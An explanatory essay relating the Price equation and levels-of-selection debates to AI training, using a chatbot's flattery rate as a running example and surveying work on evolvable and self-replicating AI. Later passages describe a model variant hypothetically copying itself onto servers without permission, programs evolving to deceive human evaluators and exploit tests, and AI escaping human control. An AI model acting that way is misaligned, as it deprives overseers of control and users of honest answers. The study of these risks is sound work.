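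The two momentum methods show how much of the sorting is convention. If $u$ is 0.9 and the gradient is steady, nine tenths of each step comes from earlier gradients in both methods. Frank classes that share as bias independent of performance in Polyak's method, but as bias linked to performance in Adam. Both methods build the running average from past slopes of the performance surface, so it could go in either category.

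### When the population has one member

Going from many vectors to one removes the variation that selection acts on. Suppose a model has a single parameter, set to 1 in one copy and 3 in another, and each copy's fitness is its relative performance, which equals half its parameter value. The fitnesses are then 0.5 and 1.5. The variance of the parameter is 1 and the slope of fitness on the parameter is 0.5, so selection raises the mean by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. If the copies start at 1.9 and 2.1 instead, the slope is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.01 and selection raises the mean by only 0.005. With a single copy at 2, the variance is zero and selection cannot change the mean.

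Gradient descent with a step size of 1 can move the single copy by 1 × 0.5, to 2.5, the same distance that selection moved the mean of the first pair. In Frank's law, this movement counts as metric times force, a product that Frank derived from the selection term of the Price equation. In the Price equation itself, all of the movement is transmission, as is any change in a population with only one unit.

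The difference comes from the metric. Replacing the fitted slope with the gradient is mathematically justified, because the slope approaches the gradient as the population shrinks. The variance, however, approaches zero, and the programmer replaces it with 1. Frank acknowledges this replacement, writing that for a single vector the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning". When he derives an ideal metric for one vector, he notes that there are no variants to supply the shares, so the analyst has to imagine some and is free to choose them. He suggests giving larger shares to imagined vectors that perform better.

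Frank defends the single-vector law by arguing that the metric, the slopes, the bias and the noise are enough to calculate how the mean vector moves, without knowing the individual vectors' shares. For example, a variance of 1 and a slope of 0.5 move the mean by 0.5 whether the population has two members or two million. He concludes that the law also describes a single vector, with the same quantities obtained in some other way. He adds that a covariance matrix is mathematically one kind of metric.

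This is a good defence of the law as a description of movement, but it does not show that the movement was selection. The same step of 0.5 could be a metric of 1 times a force of 0.5, or a bias of 0.5 with no force. This matters to a company that finds its model flatters users more after a gradient update. The company could examine the losing copies if real copies had competed, but with a single vector there are none, so it has to look at what moved the weights.

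Frank's partial reply is that training moves through many vectors over time. When noise dominates, a model wanders around a region, and the positions it visits resemble a population spread across it. Adam uses this history to set its metric. But if each position is a unit and the next position is its descendant, every position has exactly one descendant, so the selection term is still zero.

CMA-ES, by contrast, is a search method that works with an actual population. It draws many different parameter vectors around a central one and tests them, and the better ones contribute more to the next centre. It also adjusts how widely it samples, so it can avoid the loss of variation that strong selection causes in living populations.

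### The chain rule behind the resemblance

The resemblance between selection and gradient descent may have a simpler source than a shrinking population. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces both to the rule for splitting a change in a product. If $b$ and $x$ both change, and a prime marks the new value,

$$\Delta(bx) = b\,\Delta x + x'\,\Delta b$$

In the chatbot example where training changed only B, B's share of the traffic rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and its flattery rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so its contribution to the overall rate rises from 0.15 to 0.375. The change in share, multiplied by the old rate, accounts for 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of this increase. The change in rate, multiplied by the new share, accounts for the other 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Adding these two products over all units gives the Price equation.

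The rule also explains the 0.05 that moves between the two versions of that equation. This amount is the product of the two changes, 0.25 × 0.20, and an analyst can assign it to either one. When both changes are tiny, their product is negligible and the choice doesn't matter. Calculus works in that limit, and so does backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to find how each weight affects a neural network's performance. Gradient descent then uses those effects, each calculated with the other weights held fixed.

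Frank finds the same split in several other fields. Frank and Bruggeman (2020) had already shown in *The Fundamental Equations of Change in Statistical Ensembles and Biological Populations* that a general equation from thermodynamics is equivalent to the Price equation. Demographers use the Kitagawa decomposition to divide the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to differences in age mix and a part due to differences in death rates at each age. Economists use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to divide a pay gap between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education and a part due to differences in how pay relates to education.

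These parallels support Frank's claim that the mathematics is general, but they also weaken the case for always calling its first term "selection". If each age group in one country maps to the same age group in another, the age-mix part of Kitagawa's split meets Gardner's definition of selection, which allows the two assemblages to be in different places, even though few people would say that selection had made the second country older.

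Frank himself answers that the split is algebra, and that it becomes a statement about causes only when someone adds an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. For instance, the chatbot's selection term of 0.05 gives the effect of moving traffic alone only if B would have kept flattering at the same rate. It might not have if the redirected users asked different kinds of questions, and the algebra can't reveal that mistake. Economists often care most about the second part of the pay gap, which may reflect discrimination, whereas the biologist Ronald Fisher cared about the first part of his own split, which he read as the direct effect of natural selection.

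### Bourrat on fact and convention

Even Frank does not think every grouping is sensible. In his article on the levels of selection, he says that debate about which groups are biologically meaningful can improve understanding. But he thinks the answer depends partly on context and on what a researcher cares about, and that people have gone wrong by looking for an absolute answer.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat defends the view that units of selection are objective features of the world rather than reflections of the observer's interests in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (2021). In his summary of the book, in Macquarie University's *Dr Pierrick Bourrat's New Book*, he argues that treating units as conventions cannot be harmless if they are real and matter to biology. He also denies that scientific practice can be the only guide to the right units. He proposes the idea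 of a functional unit to separate genuine levels of selection from arbitrary ones. As the name suggests, such a unit has to function as a unit, regardless of which groups an analyst finds useful.

In *Moving Past Conventionalism About Multilevel Selection*, Bourrat grants that whether selection acts on groups or only on individuals can seem a matter of convention, as the helping example suggests. He then looks for a basis, other than definition alone, on which groups can be targets of selection.

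Bourrat (2024) also questions what it means for levels to conflict. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* argues that selection at one level cannot, in a strong sense, be independent of selection at another, since both may refer to the same underlying things. In the Chicago figures, for example, selection favoured richer tracts and poorer block groups inside them, but the same residents make up both counts. The opposite signs describe one set of population changes at two scales, not two separate, opposing processes.

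Bourrat writes about biology, but his distinction also applies to the chatbot. The choice between reporting results by variant or for the whole product is a convention, as is the choice between the two versions of the Price equation. But the checkpoint the company started from when it trained the new A and the number of questions each variant answered are facts. If a company wants to know how its models descend from one another, it cannot pick a mapping for convenience, even though the equation would balance.

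Frank would probably reject the grouping of answers by the first letter of the user's name because it is useless, and Bourrat because the groups are not functional units. They could disagree about a grouping that is useful but arbitrary. For example, an auditor might have traffic and flattery figures only by country and find that usage had grown fastest where the chatbot flattered most. On the permissive view, this is selection among countries, and the auditor can report its size. A realist would accept the figure as a summary of where usage grew, but would want evidence that countries function as units before calling it selection.

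## The view that units must match the causes of change

Some philosophers and biologists hold that splitting a change into terms explains it only if each term corresponds to a separate causal process. On this view, whether those countries are units of selection depends on why usage grew.

Suppose two countries start with equal usage of a chatbot. A flattering version accounts for three quarters of usage in the first country and one quarter in the second, and a plain version accounts for the rest. In both countries, users of the flattering version increase their usage by 20 per cent and users of the plain version cut theirs by 20 per cent. Total usage therefore grows by 10 per cent in the first country and shrinks by 10 per cent in the second. If the flattering version counts as 1 and the plain version as 0, the nested Price equation gives selection of 0.025 between countries and 0.075 within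 them. A quarter of the selection is therefore between countries, although the country has no effect on how users behave.

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka (2020) describe the same problem in deer. If fast deer survive better than slow ones, herds with many fast deer will do better too, even if living in a fast herd doesn't help any individual deer. The biologist George Williams called this a "fortuitous group benefit". Group selection in the causal sense requires a deer's fitness to depend on its herd as well as on its own speed, but the covariance between herds' average speed and average fitness could be the same whether or not it does. Individual and group effects can also cancel out, leaving no covariance between groups even when there is group selection in the causal sense.

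Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, concludes that every trait has a proper level of selection, the one that is "causally apt". He borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a toy that holds small grey marbles and large white ones above a divider with small holes. When a child shakes the toy, only the grey marbles fall through. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* grey marbles but selection *for* small size, because the holes block marbles by size, not colour. Similarly, if the chatbot company moved traffic to variant B because B was faster, it selected for speed, and the extra flattery was a side effect.

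### Fitness inside the transmission term

Even with the right units, the two terms may not separate the causes. The standard transmission term, $E(w\,\Delta z)$, weights each unit's change by its fitness. If a company sends more traffic to the variant that training has made worse, this term grows even though the training hasn't changed. Samir Okasha raised this objection in his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, and he therefore prefers the second version of the equation that Frank describes.

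Frank's split of the bias into two parts works for any transmission term, and it gives a three-part equation:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta z) + E(\Delta z)$$

Adding the middle term, the cross term, to the last term restores the standard form. Adding it to the first term gives Okasha's preferred form, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z') + E(\Delta z)$, where $z' = z + \Delta z$ is the mean trait of a unit's descendants.

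Suppose variants A and B start with equal traffic, and A flatters in 10 per cent of its answers and B in 30 per cent. Training leaves A at 10 per cent and raises B to 40 per cent. The company also raises B's share of traffic to three quarters, so the fitnesses are again 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The overall rate of flattery goes from 0.20 to 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.325, a rise of 0.125.

| Form | Selection | Cross term | Transmission |
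|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | – | 0.075 |
| Okasha's preferred form | 0.075 | – | 0.05 |
| Three-part | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

A quarter of all questions moved from A to B, and training had raised B's rate of flattery by 10 percentage points. The cross term is the product of these two changes, 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, and measures the extra flattery that occurred only because of both the move and the training. Economists use a similar term when they divide an industry's productivity growth among its firms.

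If every unit changes by the same amount, as when training raised both variants by 10 points, the cross term is zero and the two forms agree.

### Moving the mixture from one term to the other

Okasha's form takes fitness out of the transmission term, but it puts the effects of transmission into the selection term, since $z'$ includes whatever happened to the descendants. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives this reply in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, using the three-part equation. The cross term in that equation combines fitness and inheritance, so adding it to either of the other terms mixes the two. He concludes that neither two-part form is better in principle.

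He also gives a counterexample to Okasha's stronger claim that evolution by natural selection fundamentally requires a unit's fitness to correlate with the average trait of its offspring. In it, all parents have the same trait value, but those with the most offspring happen to have offspring with higher values. For the chatbot, suppose A and B both start at 20 per cent, training raises only B, to 40 per cent, and the company moves the same traffic to B as before because B is faster. The total rise is 0.15. Okasha's form gives a selection term of 0.05, although the variants did not differ in flattery when the company chose between them. The standard selection term is zero.

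Moving the traffic did cause 0.05 of the rise, which would have been only 0.10 without it. But that effect isn't selection on flattery. For selection, Godfrey-Smith requires that differences in the parents' trait helped cause the differences in their reproduction, and he argues that a formula relating fitness directly to the offspring's trait can't express that requirement.

Separating selection from chance is a related difficulty. Okasha proposed splitting each unit's fitness into the value expected for that kind of unit and the deviation from that value. The trait's covariance with the expected value would measure selection, and its covariance with the deviation would measure luck. Godfrey-Smith objects that a unit can reach exactly its expected fitness by accident, so the size of the deviation does not show what caused that fitness.

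Waters (2010), in *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing*, draws on Okasha's book to argue more broadly that the Price approach splits into a family of equations that divide the causes differently, and that none is uniquely correct. He argues that biologists should treat these equations as a set of tools instead of looking for a universal standard. In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha accepts many of his critics' points. He also compares the problem to the analysis of variance, a statistical method in which the separate effects of two factors add up to the total effect only if the factors do not interact.

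### When the terms have a causal reading

In later work with Jun Otsuka, Okasha gives up the search for one correct form. They instead ask what would have happened if one of the causes had been absent and everything else had stayed the same.

Without training, the company would still have moved the traffic, and the flattery rate would have been 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25. Training therefore made a difference of 0.325 − 0.25 = 0.075, which is the standard transmission term. Without the move, each variant would have kept half of the traffic, and the rate would have been 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. The move therefore also made a difference of 0.075, which is the selection term in Okasha's preferred form. Each form therefore gives one of the two differences correctly. The differences add up to 0.15, more than the total change of 0.125, because both include the cross term.

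These answers depend on assumptions about causes, which Okasha and Otsuka draw as a graph. In their basic graph, one arrow runs from a unit's trait to its fitness and another from its trait to its descendants' trait. The other causes of fitness are independent of the other causes of the descendants' trait. No arrow runs from fitness to the descendants' trait, so an analyst can imagine equal fitnesses without having to imagine different training.

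Okasha and Otsuka consider the arrow's absence realistic in biology, but the arrow may be present in machine learning. Suppose the company trains each variant on ratings from its own conversations, and B rose by 10 points only because it had three quarters of the traffic. With half of the traffic, it would have risen by 6. The overall rate without the move would then have been 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.23, so the move made a difference of 0.095, which does not appear in either form.

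Hidden links between fitness and inheritance cause a similar problem. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that increases fertility but also makes its carriers move to a place with high radiation, which shortens their lives and causes mutations in their sex cells. The move affects both the carriers' fitness and their descendants' trait, so no term in the Price equation isolates selection or transmission. Flattery could cause the same problem if it made conversations longer, and longer conversations both brought a model variant more traffic and supplied more data for training it.

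If the basic graph is right, the 0.075 due to moving traffic is the standard selection term, 0.05, multiplied by the slope of the descendants' trait on the parents' trait, which biologists use as a measure of heritability. The variants were 20 points apart before training and 30 points apart after it, so the slope is 1.5, and 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. Because the factors multiply, it makes no sense to ask how much of the rise each one contributed. The cross term disappears when the slope is 1.

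Okasha's form also needs a value for the change in any unit that leaves no descendants. Suppose that the company withdraws A completely, while B still goes from 30 to 40 per cent. The overall rate rises by 0.20, and the standard form gives 0.10 each to selection and transmission. Price's convention is to enter zero for A's change, and Okasha's terms are then 0.15 for selection and 0.05 for transmission. If A instead receives the average change among the survivors, which here is B's 0.10, both terms are 0.10.

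Okasha and Otsuka think the right value for causal analysis is the change A would have undergone if it had survived. A biologist can't observe this change in an animal that died without offspring, but a company that kept A's checkpoint can train it and measure the result. If A's rate would have risen by 4 points, the selection term is 0.13 and the transmission term is 0.07.

Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka's argument points to hidden common causes that make the effects impossible to estimate, but that they then ignore these causes for simplicity. They do assume, for most of their analysis, that the other influences on fitness and on inheritance are uncorrelated. Glymour also rejects their use of imagined alternatives and proposes partial derivatives instead, which measure the effect of a tiny change in one quantity with the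 others held fixed. In the chatbot example, the effect of shifting a small fraction of the planned traffic scales up to 0.05 for the full move if B has not yet been trained, and to 0.075 if it has. A derivative can therefore guide the next small decision, but it does not by itself divide up a large change that has already happened.

Frank thinks that Okasha, Otsuka and others use elaborate methods to reach a point that follows from the chain rule. He notes that economists have worked on the same problem for decades in studies of pay gaps, where the way they divide the gap depends on which group they use as the reference. The chain rule makes the arithmetic simpler, but the graph is still useful because it shows which assumptions could be false, such as the one about traffic and training.

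### Van Veelen's many equations

The economist Matthijs van Veelen thinks the Price equation's generality misleads its users. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), he shows that the equation belongs to a large family of equally general identities. An analyst can replace each unit's fitness with the prediction of a least-squares model fitted to the same data. As long as the model contains a constant and a linear term for the trait, the covariance with the trait stays the same and the equation still balances.

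For a model with a linear and a squared term, and fitness scaled to a mean of 1, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z = \hat\beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(z) + \hat\beta_2 \mathrm{Cov}(z, z^2) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ are the fitted coefficients. Without the squared term, this is the usual regression form of the Price equation.

Van Veelen tested the two models on artificial populations with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1. In one population the expected number of offspring was $1 + z$, and in the other it was $1 + z^2$. Offspring were identical to their parents. The true coefficients are in brackets:

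| Expected offspring | Fitted model | Linear coefficient | Squared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + z$ | Linear | 0.982 (1) | – |
| $1 + z$ | With squared term | 0.998 (1) | −0.016 (0) |
| $1 + z^2$ | Linear | 0.984 (0) | – |
| $1 + z^2$ | With squared term | 0.040 (0) | 0.944 (1) |

The linear model gives almost the same slope for both populations, although the true linear effect in the second is zero. The equation balances in all four cases, so an analyst needs ordinary statistics to tell which model fits. Van Veelen says one sign of a good model is that its coefficients stay the same when the mix of parents changes. In the second population, the linear slope would be about 0.5 if the parents' traits ran only from 0 to 0.5, and about 1.5 if they ran from 0.5 to 1. The coefficients of the model with the squared term would stay near 0 and 1 in both ranges.

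Van Veelen's earlier paper, *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues more bluntly that statisticians use regression to estimate a model's parameters and try hard to choose the right model, whereas users of the Price equation force straight lines onto relationships that may be curved.

This criticism matters when someone treats a slope as a cause. The force in Frank's law of learning is a slope of fitness on parameters, and the costs and benefits in Gardner's account of helping are slopes too. The criticism does not affect the chatbot's selection term of 0.05, because $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$ is the same under every model in the family. The chatbot example can't test the criticism either, because it has only two variants and a straight line always fits two points. A company would need to compare many variants to learn whether traffic rises steadily with flattery or only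 once flattery is very common.

Seven researchers debate the issue in signed contributions to *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* (Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues, 2023). Van Veelen argues that a split can't be tautological, free of assumptions and meaningful all at once. Bourrat replies that critics want the equation to provide a model whose predictions can fail, while supporters want it to provide a common language for comparing models and a starting point when they have data but don't know the rules of change. Godsoe sees the equation as a way to work backwards from an overall change to the individuals behind it, alongside the usual ecological models that work forwards. Werner Ulrich and Nicholas Gotelli argue that the relative sizes of the terms can be informative, as in an analysis of variance, but recommend further statistical analysis to decide which mechanism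 produced them.

These replies defend the equation as a first step, but they do not refute van Veelen's main point. Bourrat suggests adding terms to the basic split if it does not fit the data. But the split is an identity, so it fits any data, and only a model attached to it can fit badly.

### Testing a split by intervention

Biologists usually have to imagine a population without selection. An AI company that has saved its checkpoints can often rerun an update with one cause removed. The terms calculated from the update itself then become predictions about the reruns. For the update in which training raised B from 30 to 40 per cent, the predicted flattery rates are:

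| | No training | Same training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic left as it was | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Traffic moved to B | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The standard selection term, 0.05, predicts the rise when the company only moves the traffic. The simple average change, also 0.05, predicts the rise when it only trains the models. When it does both, the cross term adds another 0.025.

The predictions can fail if the redirected users ask questions that invite less flattery. The untrained B might flatter in only 26 per cent of its answers after the move, which would make the overall rate 0.22 instead of 0.25. The company would learn that a variant's flattery rate depends on who is using it, and might have to treat each combination of variant and type of user as a separate unit.

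"The same training" also needs a definition. If the training data come from users' conversations, the company can reuse the data recorded during the real update, which prevents the traffic from affecting the training, or let each rerun collect its own data, which includes that effect. In the earlier example where B learned more because it had more traffic, leaving the traffic unchanged would give a rate of 0.25 with the recorded data and 0.23 with fresh data. The extra traffic added the difference of 0.02 through training.

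The same approach can compare different units. For the update in which training raised both variants by 10 points, the terms for variants predict a rise of 0.05 if the company only moves the traffic and 0.10 if it only trains. With flattering and plain answers as the units, the whole rise of 0.15 is selection, even though 0.10 of it would disappear if the company cancelled the training. An analyst who prefers answers as units would have to show that training works by multiplying some answers at the expense of others. With the whole product or the two system prompts as the units, all 0.15 is transmission, which combines the effects of two decisions the company could have made separately.

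To test whether it selected *for* flattery, the company could use a different intervention, making B less flattering without changing its speed, and see whether the rule for allocating traffic still favours B. If the rule depends only on speed, B will gain as much traffic as before. If it depends on user ratings, B may gain less, and the company can also try several levels of flattery to check whether the gain in traffic changes linearly with flattery.

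Training the same model twice can give different results, so confirming a difference of two or three points may take several reruns, which are expensive for a large model. Outside researchers who compare products from rival companies usually can't rerun anything, but they can state which causal graph they assume so that someone with access to the models can test it.

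## The view that only things that reproduce can be units

In a stricter tradition in evolutionary biology, units of selection must vary, leave descendants at different rates and pass on their traits. Even if the company's reruns confirm that moving traffic to variant B raised the flattery rate by 0.05, B would still need to have reproduced to qualify, and answering more questions does not count as having offspring.

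### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these requirements in 1970. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote his version: individuals must differ from one another, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must be correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, which means that fitness must be heritable. In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity.

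An analyst can use the Price equation even without heredity. Suppose A and B again start with equal shares of traffic, A with a flattery rate of 10 per cent and B with 30 per cent, and the company again raises B's share to three quarters. This time it also retrains both variants until each has a rate of 20 per cent. The selection term is still 0.05, but the transmission term is −0.05, so the overall rate stays at 20 per cent. Selection occurred, but it had no lasting effect on flattery because the new variants inherited none of the difference between the old ones.

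### What gets copied and what succeeds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) uses a herd of deer to separate two roles that a unit can play. Fast deer escape predators as whole animals, but their offspring receive copies of the genes that made them fast. Richard Dawkins called the genes replicators and the deer vehicles. The philosopher David Hull replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", meaning something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others.

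In the chatbot, the file of weights and the system prompt are replicators, because the company copies both onto new servers. The running chatbot, which combines them, is the interactor. Users who dislike its answers are reacting to the combination, even if the company responds by dropping only the prompt. An analyst studying what spreads and one studying what users react to can therefore choose different units without disagreeing.

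The philosopher James Griesemer defines a reproducer by the passing of material from parent to offspring and by the offspring's development. A copied file of weights shares information with the original but no matter, so a literal reading would exclude every AI model.

### Darwinian populations by degree

In Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which Boudry and Friederich apply to AI, a population can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Marginal cases meet only some of these conditions. Empires can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

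The machine-learning candidates do unevenly on Lewontin's conditions:

| Candidate | Do they vary? | Do some leave more descendants? | Do descendants inherit their traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | Yes | Only if some process copies them | Yes, if the copy is word for word |
| Checkpoints along one training run | Yes | No, each has one successor | Mostly |
| Checkpoints that developers copy and train further | Yes | Yes, if they copy some more than others | Mostly |
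| System prompts | Yes | Yes, if the company reuses some more than others | Yes, until someone edits them |
| Model families | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Deployed products | Yes | Rarely, since most grow instead | Partly |

Agent programs that rewrite themselves can also meet all three conditions, provided that developers keep several versions and build on some more than others. Whether model variants reproduce depends on how the company handles extra traffic. If it runs B on more machines, B has reproduced, and its offspring are exact copies. If one running copy of B simply answers more questions, B has grown without reproducing.

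Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which mixes lines of descent, and redesign systems in large, planned steps. Both practices make AI development less like the clearest Darwinian cases, where small variations pass from parent to offspring along separate branches.

### Breeders and wild populations

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. Among other safeguards,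 they propose that regulators restrict replication and treat model variants as genetic material. The variant would then be the thing to track, but the proposal is a precaution, not evidence that current variants already evolve without human control.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why the team doubts that breeding keeps humans in charge. Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not help the animals escape human control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Selecting for ability could therefore also select for escaping control, just as Price's prospector collected silver while choosing for gold.

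Boudry and Friederich had already defended the comparison with breeding in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore favour selfish systems. They accept that the conditions can be met, but point out that dog breeding also meets them, and breeders have often chosen docile dogs. What selection favours therefore depends on who or what does the selecting. They add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality, and they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

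In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the *PNAS* paper, Boudry classes current selection among system prompts, full models and user prompts as domesticated evolution, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their observable behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

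Both sides accept that models can be units of selection, but the Price equation cannot settle the rest of their dispute. If B copied itself onto more servers without permission and tripled its traffic relative to A's, B's fitness would be 1.5 and the selection term 0.05, just as when the company moved the traffic. The two cases differ in who controls the fitness. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

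### When a person and an AI system could form one unit

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is stricter about what counts as reproduction. He says current language models show "persistence without descent", meaning that developers retrain and update them and the improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce independently. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, and it calls selection among existing model variants Darwinian. These correspond roughly to the Price equation's transmission and selection terms, respectively.

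Rainey's main question is when humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual, as two ancient microbes did when they merged into the ancestor of complex cells. Heavy use of AI is not enough. The combination itself must have offspring that inherit its traits. He considers three routes:

- AI systems that do not reproduce could change which people or groups do well, but would create no lineage of human–AI pairs.
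- AI systems with their own evolving lineages could become lasting partners of humans.
- Each child could receive an AI system derived from those its parents used, so that the pair is inherited together.

Companies are a borderline case because, as Rainey notes, they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system into a new setting and recruit new staff around it, producing a company that resembles its parent. An analyst could then count a company's descendants, whereas today analysts can usually measure only its growth.

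### Harris's model of self-designing programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris defines an explicit parent-offspring mapping for AI. The units are programs, and a program's parent is the program that designed it. A program's fitness, $f_n$, is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants, which differs from the chatbot's share of usage. In this model, humans control fitness but not which successors a program designs.

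Program $n$ starts with a share $x_n$ of the population. Allocating compute changes this share to $x_n f_n/\langle f\rangle$, where $\langle f\rangle$ is mean fitness. The program then designs successor $m$ with probability $Q_{mn}$, so the average trait of its successors is $z_n' = \sum_m Q_{mn} z_m$. In this notation, the Price equation is

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\langle f\rangle}, z\right) + \sum_n \frac{x_n f_n}{\langle f\rangle}\,(z_n' - z_n)$$

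Harris derives this for a biological population with random mutations, and the AI model applies the same two steps of allocation and redesign. The second term can be larger in the AI model, because an AI program may design a successor that has little in common with itself, whereas mutations usually make small changes to a genome.

Large redesigns can make immediate fitness misleading. In an invented example, programs A and B each start with one unit of compute. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

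| Generation | Compute in A's lineage | Compute in B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99.4% |

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term for the first generation is +0.5, because A receives more compute. The transmission term is 0.75 × (1 − 3) + 0.25 × (2 − 1) = −1.25. The two terms sum to −0.75, so mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.25 even though selection favoured the fitter program.

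Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If one unit of program $n$ has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, its lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation, or equivalently the geometric mean, over generations, of its mean fitness. In the example it is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's lineage takes over. The limit does not always exist, because fitness can alternate between high and low values for longer and longer periods. In that case, Harris uses upper and lower bounds.

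A descendant's lineage exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. A program can therefore lose long-run potential by designing poor successors, but its successors can't have more than it had.

The example also fails Lewontin's heredity condition at first, because the fitter parent has the less fit offspring. B wins because of what its successors can do, and testing B's own performance would not reveal this.

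Fitness does not have to rise in this model. In a single chain, where each program designs exactly one successor, there are no alternatives to select among, and fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If a tenth of A's successors were locked, the locked programs' compute would triple every generation, and A's lineage would stay ahead of B's.

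High fitness is not necessarily good for users. Harris considers a program whose fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive human evaluators, with the two evolving independently. Under the same locking condition, both rise to their highest reachable values. He suggests that using automated tests instead of human judgement to allocate compute could reduce selection for deceiving people, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

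Harris's model places programs on a tree in which each program has one parent and none appears twice. Harris acknowledges that this excludes recombination, merged codebases and the partial reuse of earlier systems. A program that combines code from two earlier programs has no place on the tree, even if it outperforms both. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how they design successors in response to one another or to humans.

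### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes small language models that reproduce and pass on copying errors. Each model's genome is a string of text that serves as both a program and training data. When run, the program builds a new neural network and trains it to output the string. Given a fixed prompt, the trained network writes out the string one byte at a time, and this output is the next generation's genome.

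The network outputs a probability distribution for each byte, and copying errors arise when the byte sampled from it is wrong. A surrounding system runs the code and does the sampling but never edits a genome. The genome is the replicator, and the trained network, whose accuracy and resource use affect how many offspring it leaves, is the interactor.

The simplest genome, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,791 bytes. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal because it broke the code. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

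To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor copier. Each model had the same amount of computation and used what remained after its own training to produce offspring. The next generation was drawn at random from all the offspring. Over 16 generations, the average proportion of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two copying errors accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. One error made the network wider, and the other raised its learning rate. In the Price equation, the errors belong to the transmission term and their spread belongs to the selection term.

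The outcome depended on how fitness was measured. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. The mutant had very high immediate fitness but a lineage exponent of zero.

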